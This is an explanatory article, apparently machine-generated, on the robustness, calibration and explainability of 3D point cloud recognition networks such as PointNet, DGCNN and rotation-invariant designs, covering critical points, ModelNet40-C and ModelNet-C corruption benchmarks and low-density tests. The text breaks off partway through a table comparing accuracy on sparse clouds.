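# Reliability and explainability of point cloud models for 3D recognition

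## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and what trust requires

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates sampled from the surfaces of objects. Point cloud models are neural networks that take such a set as input and recognise the objects in it, such as a chair, a cyclist or a parked van. Self-driving cars and robots use these models because their sensors return point clouds directly. A reliable model gives stable output when its input is noisy, incomplete or deliberately altered, and its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An explainable model lets a person find out the reasons for its decisions. Tan (2022), in *Visualizing Global Explanations of Point Cloud DNNs*, observed that researchers had paid very little attention to the trustworthiness of these networks, although people were already using them in high-risk applications.

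### From sensor to point cloud

Most scanned point clouds come from LiDAR or depth cameras. LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out laser pulses and measures distance from their reflections. Each distance, combined with the beam's direction, gives one point in space, and a full sweep of the surroundings yields many thousands of points. A depth camera, or RGB-D camera, records a distance and a colour for each pixel, and software converts each pixel into a point in space. *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* (Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran, 2026) links the renewed interest in 3D data to affordable versions of both sensors, such as Microsoft's Kinect depth camera (2010) and the Velodyne VLP-16 LiDAR (2016). Researchers usually scan outdoor scenes with LiDAR and indoor scenes with depth cameras. They can also sample points from the surface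 of a computer-designed model, which, unlike scanning, gives a clean and complete cloud.

A photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a fixed place and fixed neighbours. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, uses this grid to slide the same small filter across the whole picture. A point cloud has no grid for the filter to slide over, and a point has no neighbours until someone chooses a rule for finding them, such as "the 20 nearest points" or "everything within 10 centimetres".

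A point cloud also has no order. A computer has to store the points as a list, but listing them in a different order still describes the same object. Four points can be listed in 24 orders, and for 1,024 points the number of orders has more than 2,600 digits. A network must return the same answer for all of them, a property called permutation invariance.

Point density also varies, with more points on close surfaces than on distant ones. In *PointNet++*, Qi, Yi and colleagues (2017) name perspective, distance from the sensor and motion among the causes, and report that networks trained on evenly spaced points perform much worse on uneven ones. Finally, a scan contains only the surfaces visible to the sensor. A scan of the front of a car omits its back, and a scan of a pedestrian behind a lamp post omits the part the post hides. Combining scans from several positions fills some of these gaps,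 but Kamal and colleagues note that missing regions remain common in real datasets even after careful scanning, along with jitter and "ghost" points where no surface exists.

### PointNet step by step

Early systems converted point clouds into formats that existing networks could process. Some divided space into small cubes, called voxels, and marked each as full or empty. Memory use grows with the cube of the resolution, so these grids stayed coarse. Others rendered the object as a set of pictures (80 in MVCNN, a well-known system) and passed them to an image network. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) instead gave the raw coordinates to a network designed for sets. Most later point cloud models are based on it, and much of the research on robustness and explanation uses it as a test model.

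1. It takes 1,024 points, each with coordinates x, y and z, scaled to fit inside a sphere of radius 1.
2. A small side network computes a 3 × 3 matrix from the whole cloud, and PointNet multiplies every point by that matrix, with the aim of bringing the object into a standard pose. A second side network does the same to the intermediate features partway through step 3.
3. A shared function, built from layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear operations, turns each point into 1,024 numbers, its features. The weights are identical for every point, and the function handles each point separately.
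4. Max pooling keeps, for each of the 1,024 features, only the largest value found at any point. The result is one vector of 1,024 numbers for the whole object.
5. A few further layers turn the pooled vector into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

Leaving aside the side networks, all of this fits in one line:

f(S) = γ( MAX { h(x) : x in S } )

Here S is the point cloud, h the shared function, MAX the feature-by-feature maximum and γ the final classifier. The maximum of a list does not depend on the order of the list, so the output is permutation invariant. Taking the maximum worked better than other ways of handling order when Qi and colleagues compared them on ModelNet40, a benchmark described below. An ordinary network applied to the unsorted list of coordinates reached 24.2% accuracy, and sorting the list first raised this to 45.0%. A recurrent network,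 which processes the points one after another, reached 78.5%. Averaging the features across points gave 83.8%, and taking the maximum gave 87.1%. Adding the two side networks, with a training penalty to constrain the larger matrix, raised accuracy to 89.2%.

Wiersma (2026) points out in *Deep Learning on Meshes and Point Clouds* that taking one maximum over the whole object discards all information about neighbourhoods. The curvature of a surface depends on how nearby points lie relative to each other, but PointNet processes every point alone. PointNet++ addresses this by running small PointNets on overlapping neighbourhoods, then on groups of neighbourhoods, up to the whole object. DGCNN, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, computes features for pairs of neighbouring points and reselects the neighbours at each layer by similarity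 of features, not only by distance in space. Point transformers use attention, a weighted sum whose weights depend on how the points relate to each other, either across the whole cloud, as in *PCT* (2020), or among each point's nearest neighbours, as in *Point Transformer* (2020).

### Critical points

Max pooling also keeps most of the numbers that the shared function computes from reaching the classifier, which matters more for reliability than for accuracy. For example, a toy PointNet could have four input points and three features, with a shared function that returns each point's coordinates, so that features 1, 2 and 3 are x, y and z.

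| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Entries it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | **0.8** | **0.7** | 2 and 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | none |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | none |
| Pooled vector | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | |

A and B are the critical points because max pooling keeps their values, which determine the output. Deleting both C and D leaves the pooled vector at (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), so the classifier must return the same scores, since that vector is its only input. Deleting A lowers the first entry to 0.5, the value at C.

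Likewise, adding a point has an effect only if it exceeds one of the three maxima. A new point at (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) changes nothing, whereas one at (0.95, 0.1, 0.1) raises the first entry. In this toy case, the region where points can be added without effect contains all points with x at most 0.9, y at most 0.8 and z at most 0.7. In a trained network, this region has a more complicated outline, and Qi and colleagues call it the upper-bound shape.

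Their theorem generalises the example. For every point cloud S there is a critical set C and an upper-bound shape N such that

f(T) = f(S) for every set T that contains all of C and lies within N,

and C has at most K points, where K is the number of entries in the pooled vector. The proof is short. For each entry, pick one point that attains the maximum; K entries need at most K points, and fewer if one point wins several entries, as B does above. As long as those points are present, no entry can fall. A further point can raise an entry only if one of its features exceeds the current maximum, and N by definition excludes such points.

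The equality is exact and holds for every set in the range, including untested ones, but its scope is narrower than it may look.

At the published settings, the theorem's limit on the number of critical points has no effect, because PointNet takes 1,024 points and has 1,024 pooled entries, so every point could be critical. Experiments suggest that the critical set is smaller in practice. When Qi and colleagues plotted critical sets, the points roughly traced the skeleton of the object. When they deleted half of the input points at random, PointNet's accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, while the accuracy of VoxNet, a voxel-based network, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. Random deletion is a milder test than a deliberate attack, because it removes critical points in proportion to the rest, whereas someone trying to cause an error would remove them first.

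The theorem also assumes that the shared function depends on one point at a time. The side networks of step 2 break that assumption because their matrices depend on the whole cloud. The argument can be fixed by accounting for the side networks' critical points, since each has its own max pooling layer with 1,024 entries. The output then stays the same if all points in the three critical sets are kept and no added point raises any maximum in the three pooling layers. This triples the upper bound on the number of critical points. The fix does not work in general for PointNet++ and DGCNN, because deleting a point can change which neighbourhoods the network forms, and therefore the features of the remaining points.

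The theorem also does not apply when a critical point shifts, even slightly, because the altered cloud no longer contains the critical set. The shared function is continuous, so a small enough shift changes the pooled vector only a little, but the theorem does not specify how small a shift must be to preserve the predicted label. *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision* (Tan, 2025) reports that predictions are highly sensitive to changes at critical points and suggests average pooling as one way to steady them. Explainability researchers have also used critical points, by dropping points and recording the effect.

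### ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN

The accuracy figures above come from ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-designed models in 40 classes, mostly of man-made objects. Researchers train on 9,843 of them and test on the other 2,468. Qi and colleagues made each point cloud by sampling 1,024 points evenly over the model's surface, including parts that a scanner on one side of the object would miss. During training they rotated the objects at random, but only about the vertical axis, so the 89.2% accuracy is little evidence of how well the network would recognize a chair lying on its back.

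ScanObjectNN, released in 2019, consists of objects scanned with depth cameras in real indoor scenes, with background clutter and missing parts. It has 15 classes and about 15,000 samples, but Kamal and colleagues count only about 3,000 distinct objects among them. Of the two benchmarks, it is closer to what a robot in a building would encounter. Neither contains LiDAR scans, so results on them may not apply to self-driving cars.

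Both benchmarks are small. On ModelNet40, with 1,024 points each, PointNet++ scored 90.7% and PointNet scored 89.2%, a difference of about 37 test objects. Wiersma contrasts the tens of thousands of shapes in the dominant 3D benchmarks with the 5 billion images in LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, and warns that the data may be as much the cause as the algorithms when scores on 3D benchmarks level off.

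ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN both test point cloud classifiers, which assign one label to the point cloud of a single object that has already been found and cut out of its surroundings. A vehicle needs a 3D object detector, a model that finds, boxes and labels all objects in a full scene. Unlike a classifier, a detector can miss an object, report one where there is only empty road, or put the box in the wrong place. Driving datasets for this task include KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, all recorded with LiDAR.

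The PointNet paper includes an early attempt to move from classifying objects to detecting them. Qi and colleagues labelled every point in scans of office buildings, grouped neighbouring points with the same label, and drew a box around each large enough group. Because chairs often stand too close together to separate this way, they added a classifier that scanned the room for chairs window by window. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the volume the two boxes covered together. Mean average precision, a score that falls with both missed objects and false alarms, was 24.2% over tables, chairs, sofas and boards, compared with 18.2% for the best earlier method. These percentages are not comparable with classification accuracy, but they indicate how much of the difficulty a classification benchmark removes in advance.

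### Four questions about trust

Test accuracy is the share of correct labels on inputs much like those in training. A person who has to rely on a point cloud model needs to know more than that, and the further questions are easy to confuse. The toy network can show how they differ. Suppose its classifier uses only the first entry of the pooled vector, and returns "table" if that entry is above 0.6 and "stool" otherwise. For the cloud of A, B, C and D, the entry is 0.9, so the classifier returns "table".

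**Is the output stable?** Robustness is the degree to which a model's output stays the same when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Unintended changes, such as noise, missing points or rotation, are usually called corruptions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make the model err. Robustness to corruptions can be measured by averaging over many random cases. For deliberate changes the worst case matters, and a search that fails to find an error does not prove that none exists. A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same under every change within a stated limit. PointNet's theorem amounts to a certificate for deleting non-critical points and adding points inside the upper-bound shape. The toy network outputs "table" with or without C and D even if the object is a stool, so a stable prediction can still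 be wrong.

**Is the confidence right?** A classifier normally converts its class scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and users treat the largest as the model's confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten predictions made with confidence 0.9 are correct. An accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. One that labels 89 of 100 objects correctly but assigns 0.99 to every answer is badly overconfident, and a vehicle that slows down only when confidence is low would never slow down for its errors. Calibration is not enough either, because a classifier with the same accuracy that assigns 0.89 to every answer is well calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which 11 answers are wrong.

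An explanation is an account of why a model gave its output, in terms a person can follow. Tan distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single input, from global ones, which describe how the model behaves across a dataset or class. For point clouds, a local explanation is usually an attribution, which scores each point or region by how much it contributed to the prediction. Software then colours the points by score, and a viewer might see that the legs of a table have high scores.

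Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model relies on. In the toy network, an explanation that highlighted the critical points would colour A and B alike. This would describe the pooled vector accurately but would be misleading about the label. Deleting A lowers the first entry to 0.5 and changes the answer to "stool", whereas deleting B changes the other two entries, which the classifier ignores, so the answer stays "table". We can check the explanation here because the classifier's rule fits in a sentence. A trained network with millions of weights has no such rule to check against. Tan identifies this lack of ground truth as the main obstacle to judging explanations, and adds that the usual fallback, having a person judge whether the picture looks plausible, is more error-prone for point clouds than for images.

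## What surveys show about why accuracy was studied first

Hanxiao Tan of TU Dortmund has claimed in at least four works since 2021 that researchers neglect the explainability or trustworthiness of point cloud models. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, found "little discussion" of how explainable these networks are. In March 2022, Tan extended the complaint from explainability to trustworthiness in general. Tan (2023), in *Fractal Projection Forest*, again reported only a few explainability studies. In a 2025 dissertation, Tan criticizes the maturity of the studies more than their number, placing the research in a "nascent stage" without the standard metrics and ready-made baselines available for images. Tan also describes almost all existing methods as basic, such as those taken directly from image research.

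All four works introduce Tan's own methods, and a gap in the literature is a standard reason for offering a new method. The evidence also covers only part of trustworthiness. The three earlier studies Tan named in 2022 were all about explanation: the point-dropping work of Zheng and colleagues (2019), a 2020 study that applied a gradient-based technique from image research, and Tan and Kotthaus's own. Tan did not count research on attacks and corruptions, which also bears on trust. Even this short list depends on how explainability is defined. In 2021 Tan and Kotthaus had dismissed the point-dropping work as irrelevant to explainability, and a year later Tan counted it as explainability research.

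### Counts from other research groups

Two surveys of explanation research on point clouds appeared in 2024. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Methods Working on Point Cloud Data* (Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel, 2024) covers explanation methods for all kinds of point cloud models in 22 journal pages. *From 3D point-cloud data to explainable geometric deep learning* (Saranti, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on graph neural networks, which link points to their neighbours and pass information along the links. These include DGCNN but not PointNet, so the second survey covers only part of the field.

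Perturbation methods, which change part of the input and record how the output responds, are the largest group in the broader survey. *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation* (Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel, 2025) describes 13 works of this type. They have only eight first authors, and Tan, who most often reports a shortage of such research, wrote or co-wrote five of the works.

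Most of these works explain classifiers. One deals with segmentation, the task of labelling every point, and one with models that predict the accuracy of laser scanners. None deals with a 3D object detector, but the list is not exhaustive. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient based Visualisations* (Tayyub, 2022) combined gradients with dropping points and tested this method on VoteNet, a network for whole scenes, and on three networks for single objects.

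The counts of three studies in 2022 and 13 in 2025, from one category alone, indicate that explanation research is small and growing, and that a few people produce much of it. They don't reliably measure the change between those years, because Tan was choosing examples for a literature review. Mulawade and colleagues see a "significant gap" between point clouds and data such as images and text.

They were also introducing a method when they wrote this. Three of the five people who wrote the survey of graph networks also worked on *Enhancing trust in automated 3D point cloud data interpretation through explainable counterfactuals* (Holzinger, Lukač and colleagues), which proposes a new explanation framework. People who survey this field tend to work in it, so their judgments of its importance deserve less weight than their lists of published work, which anyone can check.

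### A survey of the accuracy literature

Kamal and colleagues' 2026 review of classification and segmentation networks represents the mainstream of the field. No section of its main text covers attacks, corruptions or explanation. They mention robustness only in passing, as an open challenge and as an area where 3D models still lag behind image models. They also write that a meaningful assessment should account for robustness and for how closely a dataset reflects real conditions.

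Their comparison of 17 architectures nevertheless has only four columns of results. Two give classification accuracy, and two give mean intersection over union, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones in segmentation. The survey's stated subject is network design, so the omission is weak evidence that the field as a whole ignores these questions, but better evidence of what researchers consider necessary when they compare networks.

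The accuracy columns still contain some information about reliability. The table below compares the accuracy of six of these networks on the clean objects of ModelNet40 and the cluttered scans of ScanObjectNN.

| Network | ModelNet40 (%) | ScanObjectNN (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.2 | 68.2 | 21.0 |
| PointNet++ | 90.7 | 77.9 | 12.8 |
| DGCNN | 93.5 | 78.1 | 15.4 |
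| PointViewGCN | 95.4 | 85.5 | 9.9 |
| ReCon | 94.7 | 91.3 | 3.4 |
| OmniVec | 96.6 | 96.1 | 0.5 |

The networks rank differently on clean objects and on scans. PointViewGCN is 0.7 points ahead of ReCon on clean objects and 5.8 points behind it on scans. DGCNN's lead over PointNet++ shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.2. A researcher who chose a network by its ModelNet40 score alone could therefore choose the worse one for scanned objects. The last column is only a rough measure of sensitivity to clutter, because the two benchmarks differ in which classes they include and how many.

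The table also contains evidence against the charge of neglect. The difference falls from 21 points for PointNet to half a point for OmniVec, which learns from other kinds of data besides point clouds. Researchers who pursued accuracy therefore also made large gains on imperfect scans. However, ScanObjectNN is only one collection of indoor objects, and a network that scores well on it could still fail under a kind of noise that the collection does not contain.

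### Attacks, explanations and tests of explanations

The literature on attacks and corruptions is large, so this research has hardly been neglected. Some attack research uses critical points, as explanation research does. *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (Tan and Kotthaus, 2023) cites four earlier works that located critical points, either by tracing which points survive max pooling or by consulting gradient maps, and used them to build adversarial examples.

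Tan's dissertation includes both this attack and several explanation methods, so it allows a comparison of the state of the two subjects. Tan compared the attack with competing attacks on four measures: the success rate, two distances between the original and the altered cloud, and the number of points moved. Some of the competitors' figures came from another publication, which works only when research groups already measure the same things. For explanations of a whole class, Tan found no comparable method for point clouds and used older techniques from image research as the baseline.

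There is even less research on whether explanations are correct. Tan observes that most explanation research, on any kind of data, produces explanations without evaluating them, and that the shortage of evaluation tools is worse for point clouds. Four chapters of Tan's dissertation are about evaluation, but the first two report experiments on image datasets such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, rather than point clouds.

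Researchers have often introduced the existing tests for point cloud explanations together with a new method, and so chose how to grade their own work. Tan and Kotthaus proposed two tests alongside their explainer, and Tan proposed a scoring formula alongside the global explanations of 2022.

Citations and the comparisons that authors could make support placing attacks and corruptions ahead of explanations, and explanations ahead of tests. This evidence does not include a count of all three literatures on one scale, so it supports the order but not any particular ratio.

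### Proposed causes

The literature suggests several reasons for the imbalance. Most of the facts are documented, but their effect on what researchers chose to study is usually inferred. A cause that slowed all work on 3D data also cannot account for why researchers studied attacks more than explanations.

Computer vision has been an active subject for more than six decades, but according to Kamal and colleagues, research on 3D data gained little traction until the early 2010s because labelled data, affordable sensors, efficient algorithms and computing power were all scarce. Some explanation techniques reached point clouds later still. Activation maximization, which synthesises an input that maximises the score of one class, dates from 2009. Tan applied it to point clouds in 2022, more than five years after PointNet, in what Tan believed to be the first study of global explanations for point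 cloud networks.

The later start of point cloud research probably explains part of the gap between it and image research. This explanation is weaker now that 3D data is a major subject, accounting for more than 15% of the papers at CVPR 2025, a leading computer vision conference.

Shared leaderboards that score only accuracy are also documented. The claim that they discouraged other research is an inference, though the 2026 survey offers a plausible mechanism. Kamal and colleagues chose overall accuracy and mean intersection over union because the literature uses these measures most. A new network therefore needs these scores, but not a robustness score, to appear in the next comparison. The convention also hides problems with accuracy. The best classifiers exceed 96% overall, but Kamal and colleagues report that accuracy on rare or small object categories is often below 50%.

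Clean synthetic data may have had a similar effect, because a researcher who trains and tests on complete, noise-free clouds sees none of the failures that would prompt a study of noise. Real scans were available early, but seldom in a form suited to classification. Among the 16 datasets that Kamal and colleagues compare, only Sydney Urban Objects both comes from LiDAR and offers a classification task. It was released in 2013 with 588 samples, compared with about 12,000 in ModelNet.

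Researchers studying explanations kept the earlier preference for clean objects. Tan's 2022 experiments used ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, another collection of computer-designed models, and Mulawade and colleagues used a subset of ShapeNet. Clean data makes corruption tests easier to run, because an experimenter can add a known amount of noise to an object and compare the result with the original shape. But relying on clean data may have made the need for these tests less obvious.

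Experiments directly support the claim that image methods fail to carry over to point clouds. Many gradient-based explanations of image networks rely on the final feature map being a coarse version of the picture, so that software can upsample the result to match the pixels. Tayyub explains that in point cloud networks, the final features and the input points differ in number and do not line up in space. Tan found another mismatch with activation maximization. On images, constraints such as blurring keep the synthetic input recognisable by smoothing differences between adjacent pixels. The order of points in a list does not show which points are adjacent, and without a further constraint the optimisation pushed individual points outward instead of forming an object.

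Both authors used the failure to motivate a replacement, but the mismatch also follows from the structure of the data. It is only partial, since gradient methods do run on point clouds, as the 2020 study demonstrated. Tan and Kotthaus object that the study's explanations highlight scattered points at edges and corners, which mean little to a viewer. Methods that perturb the input have a separate problem, because an experimenter has to decide how to remove a region from a point cloud.

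There is weaker support for the idea that accuracy was studied first because explanations of point cloud models are hard to display. Tan asserts that highlighted points or regions are more abstract than highlighted parts of an image. This is plausible, because a flat view of a 3D object hides some points behind others, but it is a method designer's judgement and not a measurement of how well viewers perform.

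Mulawade and colleagues similarly complain that scores attached to arbitrary groups of points are hard to interpret. They trained 16 segmentation networks, one for each type of object in their data, to obtain groups that a person would recognise, such as wings or wheels. Readable explanations therefore required part labels for every object type, which a classification benchmark such as ModelNet40 does not need.

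The lack of ground truth for explanations fits the order in which the subjects developed better than the other causes do. To test a model on corrupted data, an experimenter can add noise to an existing benchmark and use its labels to count the correct answers. An attack is equally easy to score, because the predicted label either changes or stays the same. No comparable labels exist for the reasons behind a prediction, and Tan and Kotthaus noted in 2021 that researchers had no accepted criterion for judging explanations. The link between this difficulty and the size of each literature is an inference. The difficulty applies to images as much as to point clouds, so it cannot explain the gap between those two fields.

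Studies sometimes report accuracy in place of a measure of explanation quality. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Machine Learning-Based Photogrammetric Point Cloud Classification* (2024) used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features, to select features for three classifiers on three datasets. It reports its results as overall accuracies between 79.36% and 91.70%. These figures measure how well the classifiers perform with the selected features, and they could be high even if SHAP had misstated the reasons for many individual predictions.

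## Tests with noisy, sparse, rotated and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have tested classifiers on artificially damaged benchmark objects since PointNet, but for years each group chose its own kinds of damage. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022) compares 16 earlier papers. Fourteen of them included tests with randomly deleted points, but only one included tests with whole regions deleted, although a real scan loses a whole region whenever one object stands in front of another.

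### How a corruption benchmark works

In early 2022, two groups published standard benchmarks modelled on ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ModelNet40-C. Ren and colleagues built ModelNet-C, which they later extended to the labelling of object parts under the name PointCloud-C. The two benchmarks differ in their corruptions and in how they score a model.

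ModelNet-C has seven corruption types:

- Scale stretches the object by different amounts along its three axes.
- Rotate turns it by a small angle.
- Jitter shifts every point by a small random amount.
- Drop Global deletes random points.
- Drop Local deletes several clusters of neighbouring points.
- Add Global scatters random points through the sphere around the object.
- Add Local grows clusters of extra points on its surface.

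Each type of corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 35 corrupted copies of the ModelNet40 test set. Researchers train on clean objects and are not allowed to add similar corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions that were absent from its training data.

The score compares a model's errors with those of a reference model, DGCNN:

CE(i) = [ E(i,1) + … + E(i,5) ] / [ R(i,1) + … + R(i,5) ]

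mCE = [ CE(1) + … + CE(7) ] / 7

E(i,s) is the model's error rate under corruption i at severity s, R(i,s) is DGCNN's error rate on the same objects, and mCE stands for mean corruption error. Suppose DGCNN's error rates at five severities of jitter are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, and another model's are 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24%. The sums are 100 and 80, so the second model's corruption error for jitter is 0.8, meaning it makes 80% as many errors as DGCNN, whose own score is always 1.

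Dividing by DGCNN's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. But where DGCNN does well, another model with only a few more errors gets a poor score. mCE also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong.

Sun and colleagues report plain error rates instead. They use 15 corruption types, again at five severities, in three groups: density changes, noise, and transformations such as rotation, shearing and bending. For two of the density types, Occlusion and LiDAR, they trace rays from a virtual sensor to the original computer model and keep only the surfaces the rays reach. For these two, they use five viewing angles in place of severity levels because they found no good way to rank occlusions by severity.

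### What the 2022 benchmarks found

The table compares six networks. The error rates on clean data come from Sun and colleagues, and the ModelNet40-C error rates come from the comparison in *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (Li, Ma and Yin, 2026). Both groups tested all six networks. "Background" is the ModelNet40-C corruption that scatters extra points around the object.

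| Network | Clean error (%) | ModelNet40-C mean error (%) | Occlusion error (%) | Background error (%) | ModelNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 9.3 | 28.3 | 52.3 | 93.6 | 1.422 |
| PointNet++ | 7.0 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 18.6 | 1.072 |
| DGCNN | 7.4 | 25.9 | 59.2 | 53.1 | 1.000 |
| RSCNN | 7.7 | 26.2 | 51.8 | 18.3 | 1.130 |
| PCT | 7.1 | 25.5 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 0.925 |
| SimpleView | 6.1 | 27.2 | 55.5 | 46.8 | 1.047 |

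Corruption multiplied the models' error rates by factors ranging from 3.0 for PointNet to 4.5 for SimpleView. SimpleView, which turns a point cloud into pictures and passes them to an image network, made the fewest errors on clean objects and the second most on corrupted ones.

The two benchmarks also rank the networks differently. PointNet++ has the lowest mean error on ModelNet40-C but does worse than DGCNN on ModelNet-C. There it makes 1.8 times as many errors as DGCNN when clusters of points are missing and 1.4 times as many under rotation. Which network ranks as most robust therefore depends on which corruptions a benchmark includes and how it averages them.

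Results for single corruption types are more informative, and some of them follow from a network's design. On ModelNet-C, PointNet makes half as many errors as DGCNN when random points are removed, but almost three times as many when random points are added. Max pooling explains both results, because it keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points. Most deleted points supply none of these values, but a stray point far from the object can replace many of them.

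Ren and colleagues warn that newer networks are close to becoming less robust, citing clean accuracy that has levelled off near 94% while mCE varies widely. Their evidence for a trend is weak because it rests on a curve fitted to nine architectures, and three of the newer ones (GDANet, PCT and CurveNet) have a lower mCE than DGCNN.

Training made more difference than architecture in these studies. Ren and colleagues combined the best-scoring design choices into a new network, RPC, which reached an mCE of 0.863. Their training method, WOLFMix, which bends objects and mixes parts of different ones, lowered DGCNN's mCE from 1.000 to 0.590 without changing its architecture. Sun and colleagues tried 3,180 configurations and got their lowest average error, 15.4%, by mixing objects in training and adapting the network to the test data during testing.

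### Rotation: built in or learned

Neither benchmark tests large rotations. Sun and colleagues rotate objects by at most 15 degrees, and Ren and colleagues exclude arbitrary rotations as a separate research topic. A robot that has to recognize a chair lying on its back needs a model that handles larger rotations, and designers have two ways to build one.

One way to handle rotated inputs is to build rotation invariance into the architecture. RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv replace raw coordinates with measurements relative to local axes on the object's surface. The axes turn with the object, so the measurements stay the same. VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN instead use features that are 3D vectors and rotate with the input. The other way is to train an unmodified architecture on rotated objects.

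*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2027) compared the two approaches on ten architectures and five datasets, two of computer-designed objects and three of scans. For ModelNet40, the researchers trained each architecture in two ways, with three random starting points (seeds) for each way. This gave 60 models, one of which reused an earlier training run. Earlier benchmarks mostly reported single scores, so readers could not tell a better design from a lucky seed.

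Their main measure is drift. A network summarises each object as a list of numbers, called an embedding, just before the final classifier. Drift is how much less similar an object's embedding becomes to that of the clean object as a disturbance goes from mild to severe. For rotation, this means from 80 to 120 degrees. The table gives the average drift on ModelNet40 before any special training, with rotation about the vertical axis.

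| Network | Rotation invariance | Rotation drift | Noise drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIConv | built in | 0.000 | 0.447 |
| RIConv++ | built in | −0.001 | 0.537 |
| RISurConv | built in | 0.002 | 0.529 |
| VN-PointNet | built in | 0.000 | 0.332 |
| VN-DGCNN | built in | 0.000 | 0.154 |
| PointMLP | none | 0.023 | 0.264 |
| PointNet++ | none | 0.066 | 0.454 |
| Point Transformer | none | 0.092 | 0.149 |
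| DGCNN | none | 0.169 | 0.105 |
| PointNet | none | 0.259 | 0.143 |

Built-in invariance works as its designers claim. The tests had at least a 97% chance of detecting an average drift of 0.05, so the fact that they detected none is informative. Measuring drift from 80 to 120 degrees could miss damage already done at 80, but ranking the networks by the accuracy they lost between clean and severely rotated objects gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

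Built-in rotation invariance tends to come with greater sensitivity to noise. Chowdhury and colleagues report effect sizes as the average drift divided by its standard deviation across objects. Under noise, these were at least 1.27 for the rotation-invariant networks RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv, compared with 0.76 for PointNet and 1.09 for DGCNN. The three invariant networks ranked among the least noise-resistant on four of the five datasets. PointNet++ is an exception, since it drifts slightly more than RIConv despite having no built-in rotation invariance.

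To find out whether training could supply robustness instead, Chowdhury and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

loss = classification loss + 0.5 × Σ [ 1 − cos( z(x), z(T(x)) ) ]

Here z(x) is the embedding of a clean object, and z(T(x)) is the embedding of a disturbed copy. The sum covers three copies: one rotated at random, one with added noise, and one without the surfaces that are hidden from a random viewpoint. The term is zero when the embeddings of all three copies point in the same direction as that of the clean object.

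Chowdhury and colleagues then tested the models on ModelNet40-C, whose corruptions they had not designed. In this test, robustness improved only where the corruption resembled the training and the models had been failing. Averaged over the ten architectures, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points under the LiDAR corruption and by 10.5 under occlusion. Both remove surfaces, as one of the training disturbances did. Scattered background points left as much room for improvement, with accuracy at only 30%, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points because nothing in the training resembled them. Rotation and Gaussian noise were part of the training but had caused few errors beforehand, so accuracy changed by little more than a point.

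In a control experiment, the networks trained on the disturbed copies without the extra term. Accuracy rose even more under LiDAR (17.0 points) and occlusion (12.3 points), but fell by 5 to 6 points under rotation, shearing and bending. The gains therefore came from the copies, and the extra term limited the drops in accuracy.

With this training, invariant and ordinary architectures reached about the same accuracy. Over three seeds, RIConv++ averaged 82.1% on corrupted objects and PointNet++ averaged 82.3%. Which one scored higher depended on the seed, so a single run could not rank them reliably. DGCNN, an ordinary network from 2018, reached 80.5% without this training, less than two points below the best models trained with it. The training also failed on RISurConv, whose accuracy on clean objects fell from about 90% to 72%.

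Built-in rotation invariance still gave higher accuracy on rotated objects than training on rotations did. Chowdhury and colleagues rotated 300 test objects in steps of 10 degrees about four kinds of axis, and RIConv++'s accuracy stayed between 90.7% and 94.7% at every angle. When they trained the five ordinary networks on a much wider range of rotations, these also became nearly insensitive to angle but were less accurate than RIConv++. On average, PointMLP was 3.7 points behind it and PointNet++ was 10.4 points behind. The wider training also reduced DGCNN's accuracy on clean, upright objects from 95.0% to 84.7%.

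In an earlier version of this test with only 30 objects, the ordinary networks seemed to begin falling behind at particular angles. This pattern disappeared with 300 objects. All the ModelNet40 results come from ten classes, so they are not comparable with published scores on all 40. The ten exclude bottles, vases and cones, which look the same when turned about the vertical axis.

### Very sparse clouds

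A car 80 metres away returns far fewer points than one at 10 metres. The ModelNet40-C corruption that thins out parts of an object raises error rates only modestly, to between 10% and 17% for the six networks in the first table. In *Low-Density 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Ben Jmaa and Chaieb (2026) removed many more points. They trained four networks on ModelNet40 with 1,024 points per object and tested them with as few as 64 randomly chosen points.

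| Network | Accuracy with 1,024 points (%) | Accuracy with 64 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Point-TnT | 92.79 | 38.17 |
| PointNet++ | 92.42 | 35.45 |
| DGCNN | 93.27 | 4.62 |
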